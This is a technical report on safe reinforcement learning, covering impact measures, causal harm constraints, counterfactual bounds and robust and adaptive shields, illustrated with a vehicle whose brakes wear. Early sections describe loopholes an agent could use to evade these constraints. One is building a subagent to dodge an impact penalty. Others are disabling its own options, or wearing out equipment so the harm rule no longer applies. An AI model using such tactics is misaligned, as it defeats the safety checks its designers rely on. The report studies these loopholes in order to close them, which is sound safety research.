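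Even a correct total does not give the agent a reason to repair the damage. Under the stepwise baseline, once the agent has been penalized for a stop's wear, the worn brakes become part of the next baseline, so having them repaired does not cancel any of that penalty. Under the inaction baseline, new brakes would reduce the penalty. A designer would want this incentive to undo earlier changes in the case of the brakes, though not in the case of the vase.

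### An idle agent with a busy machine

Stuart Armstrong found a more general weakness in the stepwise baseline. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he considers an agent that builds a second machine, a *subagent*, to pursue its goal, and does nothing itself from then on. The agent also does nothing in the baseline, so in a deterministic environment the actual and baseline states are identical, and the penalty is zero no matter what the subagent does.

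Worn brakes have the same effect as a very crude subagent. The damage is already in the environment, so the agent can behave just as the default policy would and still crash. Armstrong remarks in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that even a rolling boulder could serve as the subagent.

Krakovna replied that this is a problem of delayed effects, which rollouts are meant to capture. A simulated future in which the agent stays idle still includes whatever the subagent does. The measure therefore penalises the agent for building the subagent if the subagent's behaviour affects at least one *auxiliary reward*, a sample goal for gauging how much the agent's prospects have changed. Designers can pick a goal that almost any subagent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent's creation.

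Armstrong answered that a penalty for building the subagent is not enough unless it exceeds the penalty for the alternatives. The penalty is zero after construction, so building a subagent might incur a smaller total penalty than almost any other way of getting something useful done. Krakovna agreed that the alternatives matter, and added that the agent might gain by avoiding repeated penalties. For example, doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, so a penalty calculated with rollouts can apply repeatedly as a driver turns the wheel. An agent that leaves the driving to a subagent avoids these penalties.

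The longer post gives an example in which even the full inaction baseline fails. A robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. It starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty if it gets any closer, so it has to take a winding corridor of 28 moves to the blue button. A subagent can take the direct route in 9 moves, because the penalty depends on the first robot's distance from the red button, not the subagent's. The robot therefore gains by building the subagent if doing so takes fewer than 19 moves and incurs no penalty. The subagent still cannot press the red button without a penalty, since the first robot could then obtain the red reward just by waiting. Building the subagent thus weakens the penalty from a limit on what the agent could do to a limit on what actually happens.

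Armstrong adds that the agent does not need a subagent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can avoid it by restricting its own future actions. For example, if the robot disables its ability to turn while walking, it can take the direct route itself without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the red button. This is a self-altered trigger, since the agent's earlier action removes the condition under which the penalty applies.

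Armstrong thinks the trick largely defeats *attainable utility preservation*, which tries to limit an agent's power by penalising changes in how well it could pursue other goals. Relative reachability does better because it penalises a loss of options, which a subagent does not hide. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. But increasing the weight has no effect when the difference being penalised is zero. These escapes are theoretical and assume an agent that can plan the whole manoeuvre, so they do not show that training would produce such an agent.

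### Damage that the model records as bad luck

Starting the comparison earlier does not help if the causal model has no equation for wear. Vaskov and colleagues write each next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise variable, which they note is always possible. The noise variable can account for whatever the state and action do not, including effects that the agent caused.

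Counterfactual inference correctly recovers a deceleration of 2 m/s² from the crash at 5.7 m/s. In a model without wear, the only possible cause is poor grip on the road. The careful driver in the replay therefore also brakes at 2 m/s² and crashes at 5.7 m/s, so the agent is excused even if the comparison starts before the first hard stop.

Another option is to draw fresh noise for the default policy instead of keeping the inferred noise. Vaskov and colleagues mention a *stability parameter*, from work by Lucas and Kemp, that mixes the two. The following table, calculated for this report, gives the vehicle's harm in units of squared impact speed for two crashes at 5.7 m/s, one with worn brakes on a dry road and the other with new brakes on ice. Worn brakes and ice each halve the deceleration. The calculation assumes that ice is so rare that fresh noise almost always gives good grip.

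| Causal model | Brakes worn by the agent | New brakes on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Contains wear, infers the noise | 32 | 0 |
| Lacks wear, infers the noise | 0 | 0 |
| Lacks wear, draws fresh noise | 32 | 32 |

Only the model with wear is right in both cases. It accounts for the hard stops, so it predicts weak braking in the first case, which leaves no shortfall to attribute to the road. In the second case it predicts strong braking, attributes the shortfall to ice, and applies the same ice to the careful driver. The model that draws fresh noise is right about the worn brakes only because it doesn't use the evidence about the road, and for the same reason it wrongly attributes the effect of the ice to the agent.

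Mixing the two kinds of noise does not help, because the rule still assigns the agent the same harm for the brakes as for the ice. If the model keeps the inferred noise with probability q and otherwise draws fresh noise, the default policy's average violation is 32q in both cases, and the harm is 32(1 − q) in both, for every q.

Whether an agent would learn to use this gap depends on where it trains. In a simulator that doesn't model brake wear, hard stops never weaken the brakes, so the agent cannot discover the gap. An agent that learns on real roads would find that hard braking saves time and that the harm constraint never penalizes the wear. Vaskov and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this problem because the simulator's equations and noise were known.

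The missing mechanism leaves a trace. Noise should be independent of the agent's earlier actions, but here the inferred grip would decline as hard stops accumulated, even in dry weather. Li and colleagues' method assumes that outcomes and transitions for a given state and action follow the same distribution over time, and unrecorded wear violates that assumption. A designer could check for this drift, but attributing it to the agent would also require a comparison with vehicles that brake gently, because brakes might also deteriorate with age.

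### One set of probabilities, many causal models

A model can correctly predict the results of every action without settling whether an action causes harm. In the earlier example of braking and swerving, braking fails on an icy road and swerving fails when the next lane is blocked. The two situations are equally likely, so each action leads to a crash with probability 0.5. A model that contains only these probabilities, and not the situations behind them, can't determine whether a vehicle that swerved and crashed would also have crashed by braking.

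| Relation between the two outcomes | Probability that braking would also have crashed |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the actions would crash | 0 |
| The outcomes are independent | 0.5 |
| Both actions would crash, or neither would | 1 |

All three causal models give each action a crash probability of 0.5. Trying the two actions more often cannot show which model is correct, because the vehicle can never both brake and swerve at the same moment. Statisticians call a quantity that such data cannot determine *non-identifiable*. In the original example the first row is correct, but only someone who knows about the ice and the blocked lane can tell.

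Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate how far the answers can differ. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and let p̃ be the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. Across all causal models that fit the transition probabilities, the counterfactual probability can be anything from

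max{0, (p̃ − (1 − p))/p} to min{1, p̃/p}.

When p and p̃ are both 0.5, the range runs from 0 to 1. When p = 0.9 and p̃ = 0.6, it runs only from 0.56 to 0.67, because an outcome that was almost certain carries little information about the noise. A deterministic model gives a single value, so the question did not arise for the vehicle's brakes. These formulas give the bounds directly, whereas earlier exact methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

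Researchers usually pick one causal model, most often the *Gumbel-max* model. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the largest sum. For a counterfactual, it keeps random numbers consistent with what happened.

A toy case shows how much this choice can matter. From state 0, a process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose the process is in state 0 and moves to state 1. The Gumbel-max model gives a probability of 0.35 that it would have moved to state 0 if it had been in state 1 instead, but the bounds on that probability are 0 and 1. Lally and colleagues find 0.35 hard to justify, since the observed move excluded states 0 and 2 equally and gives no reason to depart from 0.4.

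They narrow the bounds with two assumptions:

- *Counterfactual stability*: a different action can change the observed outcome to another one only if it raises the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.
- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: the observed outcome cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than its ordinary probability there, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more likely.

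In the toy case, stability alone leaves the range at 0 to 1, and adding monotonicity narrows it to exactly 0.4. These assumptions can excuse a harmful action, even though both sound reasonable. For the swerve, stability implies that braking would certainly have led to a crash too, because switching to braking does not raise the probability of a safe outcome. In the original example, braking would have been safe every time the swerve led to a crash.

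The same reasoning applies whenever the only outcomes are crash and no crash. Under stability, an action that is no more likely to crash than the default policy never causes harm. The harm constraint therefore permits the swerve, as the constraint on average effects did, even though catching such cases was the harm constraint's main advantage. This follows from the theorems of Lally and colleagues, who do not discuss the example. They advise dropping either assumption where it does not fit the environment.

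In practice, the width of the bounds depends mainly on how random the environment is. In a grid world with fairly reliable movement, the average width was 0.10 without the assumptions and 0.08 with them. In a less reliable version, it was 0.65 without them and 0.55 with them. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it was 0.14 in both cases. These averages leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero. Lally and colleagues then looked for policies that do well under the least favourable causal model. Over 100 observed runs in each of five environments, their policies had a better average worst case than those from the Gumbel-max model. In the less reliable grid world, for example, the average was −81 for their policies and −230 for the Gumbel-max policies.

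Planning for the worst case is less straightforward for a harm rule, because the designer must decide which end of the range to use. If the designer uses the smallest harm that fits the probabilities, the rule never penalizes the agent for swerving. Using the largest harm penalizes every crash in full, as if braking would always have been safe. This is cautious, but it also pushes the agent to stick to the default policy, even when swerving is safer. If swerving crashed only 30% of the time and braking 50%, the rule would still penalize every crash from swerving, while the default policy by definition causes no harm.

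The correlation ρ that Li and colleagues assume between the outcomes of the two actions fills the same gap. If both outcomes follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the chosen action, and r′ and σ′ are those for the reference action. Suppose that the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, but 13% if ρ is 0.9, and it approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of values, which shows how sensitive the result is but not which value is true.

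In practice, designers also have to estimate the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the same three researchers' earlier bounds to cover this second uncertainty. It replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval and computes bounds that hold for every causal model of every environment within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true environment with at least 90% probability, for example, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% probability too.

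Their test in the more reliable grid world separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It bounds the average reward that a better policy would have earned on 100 observed runs, where the true value is 333:

| Data used to estimate the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

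A hundred times as much data narrows the gap from 215 to 148, but even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves a gap of 138, which is due entirely to the choice of causal model. The guarantee also assumes that the environment still behaves as it did when the data were collected, so intervals estimated with new brakes would not hold for worn ones.

The researchers use the bounds to find the fewest actions that would have to change to produce a better outcome under every admissible model. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, and changing two would have led to the goal on more than 60% of them. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed. A rule based on that model could therefore assign responsibility to a single action even though changing that action might not have prevented the outcome.

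### Reopened or relocated?

In the original example, the vehicle could accelerate until the rule no longer applied, even though the designer's model of the dynamics was exact. A causal rule *reopens* the loophole if the agent can still escape when the causal model is correct, and *relocates* it if escape now depends on an error in that model.

The agent can reopen the loophole by wearing out the brakes that the default policy relies on. The rule applies only if the default policy would have done better from the current state, and the agent's earlier actions make that condition false, just as accelerating did. The designer can close the loophole again without learning anything new about brakes, by starting the comparison earlier and choosing a default policy that remains sensible over a long period. The comparison then has to cover months instead of seconds.

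Leaving out the equation for wear moves the loophole into the causal model. No choice of starting point or default policy helps, because the model gives the careful driver the same weak brakes. The designer can fix this by adding wear to the state, but only if they think of it.

The choice among causal models fits neither description. Every transition probability may be right, leaving no fault for further testing to find. The ambiguity also exists before the agent acts, so the agent does not switch anything off. It can still benefit by favouring gambles that are excused under the designer's chosen assumption, such as the swerve. Shields do not have this problem, because they depend only on what can follow each action, not on what would have followed a different one.

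## Does planning for a whole set of possible dynamics close the gap?

Planning for a set of possible dynamics, called an *uncertainty set*, closes the gap only for changes that stay inside the set. A *robust shield*, which is safe for every member of the set, keeps its guarantee even if the agent's actions move the environment from one member to another. But designers usually size the set by measurement error, so it shrinks as data accumulate and covers fewer of the changes the agent could make later.

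### An adversary that chooses the dynamics

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a with a set of distributions, 𝒫(s, a). Designers treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary adversary chooses distributions from these sets. A policy counts as safe only if it meets the specification whatever distributions the adversary chooses.

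For the vehicle, the set might contain every braking strength from 2 to 4 m/s². The designer computes the safe region with the weakest brakes, which gives v² ≤ 4d. Full braking preserves this inequality however the brakes vary within the range, including when they wear gradually from 4 to 2 m/s². The drawback is that the vehicle must slow to 5.7 m/s by the time it is 8 m from the obstacle, where the original shield allowed 8 m/s.

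The outcome depends on whether the adversary chooses once or can change its choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) compares the two cases in an example where a process moves between two states and earns a reward whenever it stays where it is. One possible set of transitions always leads to the first state, and the other always leads to the second. The process earns some reward if the adversary has to pick one set or a fixed mixture of the two, but none if the adversary can alternate between them.

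The difference disappears if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state and action independently of the others. For a fixed rule that maps states to actions, Grand-Clément proves that the worst discounted return is then the same whether the dynamics stay constant or vary with the whole history. A designer who has protected against unknown dynamics is therefore also protected against changing dynamics, provided that the changes stay inside the set.

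### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for this game. They start with a function β that bounds the probability of a violation from each state if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. They calculate it with the *robust Bellman operator*,

(ℬβ)(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise minₐ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′)β(s′).

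The sum runs over the possible next states s′. If applying the operator does not raise β anywhere, then β is a valid upper bound.

The shield also keeps a *violation budget* y, the probability of a violation it still allows from the current point on. With each action, the agent proposes a budget v(s′) of at least β(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of these budgets is at most y under the worst distribution in the set. If the agent chooses its action at random, the shield averages over that choice as well.

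Suppose the vehicle is on a wet road with a budget of 0.05. Driving fast for one step makes it slip with a probability between 0.01 and 0.04, and driving slowly never does. After a slip, even the best driving leads to a crash half the time in the worst case, so β is 0.5. Without a slip, β is 0. If the agent drives fast and proposes a budget of 0.5 after a slip, the budget v without a slip has to satisfy

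0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × v ≤ 0.05,

so v can be at most 0.031. A step without a slip thus uses up more than a third of the budget. After a slip, the budget rises to 0.5 because no lower risk is achievable from there.

If the slipping probability could be as high as 0.12, driving fast would carry a worst-case risk of 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, which is over the budget of 0.05. The shield would still let the agent drive fast with a probability of up to 5/6 and slowly otherwise, because 5/6 × 0.06 = 0.05.

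Keeping a budget avoids a weakness of simpler probabilistic shields. Heck and colleagues show that a shield that assesses each state separately may admit two actions whose risks are each acceptable but together exceed the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, their shield admits every policy that is safe against every adversary. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the shields it covers have no information about what the agent would have done if chance had led to a different state. The budget makes the agent commit to this in advance. For example, if chance leads to one of two states with equal probability and the limit is 0.5, the agent can reserve a budget of 1 for either state, but not for both.

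### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that an agent that has followed the shield so far can always keep following it, and that every policy that does so keeps the probability of a violation within the limit against every adversary. The limit holds because the shield never lets the average budget rise above the starting budget, whichever distribution the adversary picks. The budget must be 1 at a bad state, so the average budget at any time is at least the probability that a violation has already happened.

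The adversary may base each choice on the full history of states and actions. Theorem 1 therefore covers an environment in which the probability of slipping rises after every hard stop, as long as the dynamics stay in the set.

Theorem 3 applies to a real environment whose transition probabilities are unknown. The designer samples each action in each state many times and calculates a *Clopper–Pearson interval* for each transition probability, a range that contains the true value with a chosen level of confidence. Together, these intervals form the uncertainty set. By Theorem 3, if the set contains all the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield meets the specification in the real environment. The safety guarantee therefore has the same confidence level as the set, which is 95% in the experiments.

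### Experiments with learned sets

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in two variants of three environments:

| Environment | Requirement | Requirement in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps, with probability at least 0.5 | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below, with probability at least 0.5 |
| Gridworld with bombs | Never reach a bomb, with probability at least 0.5 | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for the next step, with probability at least 0.99 |
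| Pacman | Avoid the ghost, with probability at least 0.95 | Avoid it when moves sometimes slip, with probability at least 0.5 |

The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared robust shields with a shield that used the true probabilities and one that used *point estimates*, the observed frequencies without any margin. The robust shields met the required probability wherever the researchers could build them. The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman.

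With too few samples, the sets were so wide that no robust shield could satisfy the requirement, as in the slippery version of Pacman. With more samples, the robust shields became less cautious, and their rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

Each safety figure comes from 15 test runs, averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to tell a satisfaction rate of 0.99 from one of 0.95. The theorem is stronger evidence for safety. A more important limitation for agent-induced change is that the researchers sampled and trained in the same simulators, whose transition probabilities never changed.

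### Why more data can leave less protection

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not discuss agents that change their environment, so what follows is an inference from their two theorems. Theorem 1 allows the dynamics to depend on what the agent has done, but Theorem 3 assumes that the samples come from the same fixed environment the agent will act in. The argument for the shield would still hold if the environment changed but stayed within the set of possible dynamics. However, the 95% confidence applies only to the environment that produced the samples, as does the confidence in Lally and colleagues' intervals.

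Grand-Clément states the same assumption in an exercise on robust planning in general. If the set of possible dynamics is built from samples of fixed transition probabilities, the chance that a policy achieves its promised worst-case return is at least the chance that the set contains those probabilities. This no longer follows if the agent alters the probabilities afterwards.

Suppose the vehicle drives fast in n trials with new tyres and never slips. The upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of slipping is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The agent's driving then wears the tyres until the probability of slipping in one fast step is 0.02. In the table, the shield limits the risk of a crash to 1% per run, a slip ends the run with a crash half the time and safely otherwise, and slow driving carries no risk.

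| Trials without a slip | Upper bound on slipping | Fast steps the shield allows | Crash risk with worn tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | One, with probability up to 0.55 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0037 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.00037 | 54 | 33% |

Only the first set includes the worn tyres. After 10,000 trials, the designer knows the new tyres very well, so the shield permits 54 fast steps, but once the tyres wear, each step is over 50 times as dangerous as the shield allows for. The extra data improved the estimate and the reward but removed the margin that would have covered the wear.

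The intervals the method actually uses are wider than these, because the 95% confidence must hold for all transitions together. The gridworld has 225 states and five actions, so it could have up to 253,125 transitions. Dividing the permitted error equally among them raises the three upper bounds to about 0.149, 0.016 and 0.0016. A slipping probability of 0.02 would still be in only the first set.

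A small sample is still not a good safety measure, because the margin it leaves depends on how many trials the designer happened to run, not on how much the agent can wear the tyres.

### Transitions and states outside the set

A changed probability may stay inside the set of possible dynamics, but a new kind of event usually falls outside it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that sampling alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. They therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has a probability of at least p_min. In the second case, they rule out unseen transitions from a state and action once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than 1 − p_min.

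For example, suppose p_min = 0.01 and we again use a single 95% interval. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the lower bound on the probability of not slipping is 0.9963. This is more than 1 − p_min = 0.99, so the method treats slipping as impossible. The set would then exclude worn tyres that slip with probability 0.003, even though this is below the upper bound of 0.0037 in the table.

The designer cannot leave every unseen transition in the set. The adversary could then jump from any state straight to a bad one with some small probability at every step. Over an unlimited run, these jumps would make a violation certain in the worst case, so no shield could meet a requirement to avoid bad states forever.

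States missing from the model are a more basic problem. If a vehicle damages its steering and the model has no state for a vehicle that cannot steer, no interval around the existing probabilities describes what happens next. A set can still cover damage whose effect resembles one the model already includes, such as weaker braking.

### Bounded disturbances and barrier functions

Reachability analysis uses the same kind of game for continuous motion, with a bounded disturbance as the adversary. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the disturbance can react to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control. This gives the disturbance an advantage at each moment and makes the safe region conservative. Like the robust shield, the analysis covers a reaction to the agent's behaviour if that reaction stays within the disturbance bound.

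Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, let the limit on the model's error depend on both the state and the control. Their guarantee holds if the real errors stay within these limits in every state. They estimate each limit as three times the standard deviation of five neural networks' predictions, and acknowledge that this may not match the real errors.

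The goal of one experiment was to find states from which a controller could keep a pendulum within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. The networks were trained on 300 samples. Using only the average prediction produced a region that included unsafe states. A single error limit, large enough for the worst state, left no safe states. Limits that varied with the state and control produced a non-empty region containing only safe states.

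Another test used a small robot carrying a load inside a rectangular area. A filter based on a standard model of a simple car let the robot leave the area, while one based on a learned model and its error limits kept it inside. The learned model came from about 120 five-second drives with the load already on board. The experiment therefore supports measuring the system as it will be used, but it does not test changes to the robot after the measurements.

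A *control barrier function* is a function h that is non-negative in a safe region, together with a condition on how fast h may fall. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that safety depends on finding a valid function, which is often difficult. A common way to make such functions robust is to add a margin to the condition but keep a function designed for the original model. Wang and colleagues criticise this because it assumes the function is also valid for the real system, and it is hard to tell when that stops being true.

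The function h = 8d − v² is suitable for the vehicle when its brakes deliver 4 m/s². If the brakes are worn and deliver only 2 m/s², h falls at a rate of 4v even under full braking. No action then satisfies the condition at the boundary, and adding a margin only makes the condition stricter. The designer has to replace the function with h = 4d − v².

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned linear model with a robust barrier function that looks several steps ahead. It reports far fewer violations than earlier methods in systems with many variables, with no loss of task performance. This is evidence that the approach can scale, but reducing violations is a weaker result than guaranteeing safety against every disturbance within a limit.

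### Robust shields from old data

Sometimes the designer cannot collect new data and has only a record of how an earlier policy behaved. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such a dataset. They assume that the unsafe states and possible transitions are known, and that a single Markov decision process generated the data. They put an interval around each estimated transition probability so that, with a probability of at least 90%, every interval contains the true value.

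They use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) for N samples and a permitted error δ. For a single transition and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.136 after 100 samples, 0.043 after 1,000 and 0.014 after 10,000. These margins are much wider than the Clopper–Pearson bounds for an event that never occurred in the samples. If the estimated slip probability is near zero, the set would still include worn tyres that slip with probability 0.02 after 1,000 samples. The cruder method happens to cover more wear, which again shows that the size of such a set has little to do with the agent.

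The shield admits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still have a probability above 1 − θ of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. It repeats this test in each state without counting the risks the agent has already taken. With θ = 0.2, which Galesloot and colleagues use in three of four benchmarks, the shield could repeatedly admit an action that crashes 15% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a safe route to the target still available. Even if the model were exact, five attempts would carry a 56% chance of a crash. The guarantee therefore covers each admitted action followed by the safest possible behaviour, not the run as a whole.

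Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest benchmark, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better on average than all the runs without it, at every dataset size. In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the earlier policy got worse as data accumulated. The intervals had narrowed while θ stayed the same, so the shield allowed riskier actions. This is the same loss of margin as in the tyre example, and it happened even though the environment had not changed.

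Old data have a further weakness if the agent can change its surroundings, because they record only how the environment responded to the earlier policy. If that policy braked gently, the dataset doesn't show how quickly hard braking wears the brakes, and the new policy may brake much harder. More data from the earlier policy would narrow the intervals but still include no hard braking. Some designers keep collecting data after deployment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes a shielding method first developed for fixed datasets and continually updates the shield.

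### The price of caution

Planning for a wider set of possible dynamics protects against more changes but also blocks more actions that would have been harmless. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a robust shield prevented every violation in the tests, while a version that ignored disturbances did not. In the hardest task, steering a particle that could not move freely in every direction, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

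Rectangular sets can make the shield even more cautious, because they let the adversary choose the worst value separately for each state and action. Brake wear is a single quantity, so a vehicle with weak brakes on one street also has weak brakes on the next, but a rectangular set leaves out this connection. The omission makes no difference when stopping in front of an obstacle, because weaker brakes are always worse there. But if strong brakes are dangerous in one place (because they cause skids) and weak ones in another, the shield has to prepare for a combination that no real vehicle could have.

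Keeping the connection makes the calculation much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below a certain level can be NP-hard, and NP-hard problems have no known efficient solution. A rectangular set adds extra caution, but it lets designers solve the problem step by step.

### Sizing the set by what the agent can do

A designer could instead base the set on the largest change the agent's actions can cause. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) makes a similar point about perception errors, which a designer can always cover with large enough bounds, although larger bounds require more caution. To set such bounds for changes the agent causes, the designer needs knowledge of the equipment, because samples taken before a change do not reflect it.

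That knowledge could come from a limit on how fast the dynamics can change. In *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Ornik (2019) assumes that the designer knows a system's dynamics at only one point and has a bound on how quickly they vary from there. This is enough to find states that the system can reach under all the dynamics that remain possible. Ornik's bound limits how much the dynamics differ between states, but a bound on how much each action changes them could serve the same purpose here.

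Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that each hard stop weakens the brakes by at most 0.001 m/s². After k hard stops, the set of possible braking strengths runs from 4 − 0.001k to 4 m/s². The distance the shield must allow for stopping from 8 m/s then grows from 8 m with new brakes to 9.1 m after 500 hard stops, 10.7 m after 1,000 and 16 m after 2,000. The agent's own behaviour widens this set, unlike a set based on sampling error, which only narrows as the designer takes more measurements.

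The shield has to include the number of hard stops in the state, which makes the model larger. This is feasible in small problems. For example, the media streaming environment of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already counts how often the agent has used the fast download, and has only 1,040 states. The count also changes the agent's incentives, because each hard stop now makes it somewhat slower later.

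A designer can specify such a set without fully describing the mechanism. A designer who instead adds brake wear to the model as an ordinary variable has to describe how it develops, and may still overlook overheating or a heavier load. A braking range of 2 to 4 m/s² covers all of these causes, alone or together, as long as the brakes never deliver less than 2 m/s². If they deliver 1.9 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s on the edge of the safe region hits the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s.

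The lower limit on deceleration therefore needs some basis other than covering every conceivable change. Brakes can fail completely, and if the set includes a deceleration of zero, the safe region shrinks to v² ≤ 0, so the shield certifies only a stationary vehicle.

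## Can a shield that revises its model keep up with changes the agent causes?

A shield that revises its model can keep up with an agent's changes if they develop gradually and show up in the shield's measurements before they cause harm. Such an *adaptive shield* needs less advance knowledge than a robust one, because observations replace the designer's guess about how weak the brakes might become. But most adaptive shields rely on the environment staying fixed while they learn about it. The most flexible kind can also revise the safety specification, which could give the agent a new way to escape it.

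### Inferring hidden parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* concerns robots whose motion depends on quantities they cannot observe, such as mass and friction. The method predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

Neural networks learn the functions gᵢ in advance from 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, the method only refits the weights bᵢ to recent transitions, which is quick. For the vehicle, one function might describe motion with strong brakes and another might describe motion with weak brakes, so brake wear would shift weight from the first function to the second.

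The shield allows for prediction errors by *conformal prediction*, which sets a margin Γ from the sizes of past errors. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, Γ is the 99th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts the margin as new errors are observed. The shield samples several actions from the agent's policy and predicts where each would lead. An action passes if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than 2Γ. This allows for an error of Γ in the robot's position and another in the obstacle's. If no action passes, the shield takes the one with the largest predicted distance.

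If prediction errors stay within Γ with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The bound is δ if the shield always finds a safe action, and 1, which guarantees nothing, if it never does.

The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks, combining the shield with a training penalty for actions likely to lead to violations. They trained the robots with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 and tested them with values outside that range. The combination consistently had few violations for the reward it earned, even compared with methods given the true parameters. Each result comes from only three training runs.

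The hidden parameters are drawn at the start of each episode and stay fixed until it ends. This works for brakes that wear out over months, because they barely change during one journey and are estimated again on the next, but not for a long descent on which the agent overheats them.

### Correcting a reachability model

Other adaptive shields start from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For the vehicle, its value function is d − v²/(2b), the distance left after full braking. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) begin with an approximate model and account for how its local mismatch with the real system affects safety, which makes the filter more conservative. They used the filter to let a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, learn in the real world with minimal human intervention.

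The worn brakes from the earlier example illustrate what a mismatch in terms of safety could mean. Half a second of braking from the edge of the safe region left the vehicle at 4.25 m and 7 m/s, where the model's value is −1.9 m instead of the predicted zero. A filter could respond to this unexplained drop by requiring a larger value in similar states. This correction works whoever caused the mismatch, but only after someone observes the drop. Lu and colleagues address mismatch that comes from an approximate model, not from a robot that wears itself out.

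Another option is to compute the value function for many conditions in advance. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) makes friction an input, so that one function covers coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The filter kept a full-scale car near the limit of its grip within its lateral boundaries in every session. The shield still needs the correct friction value when conditions change. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) recomputes the safe region while the robot moves, but leaves testing with disturbances that shift during a mission to future work.

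### Learning transition probabilities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method counts transitions while the agent learns, puts an interval around each estimated probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability in the worst case. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

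A cautious shield may block an action merely because data on it are scarce, and blocking it keeps the data scarce. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random 5% of the time during training.

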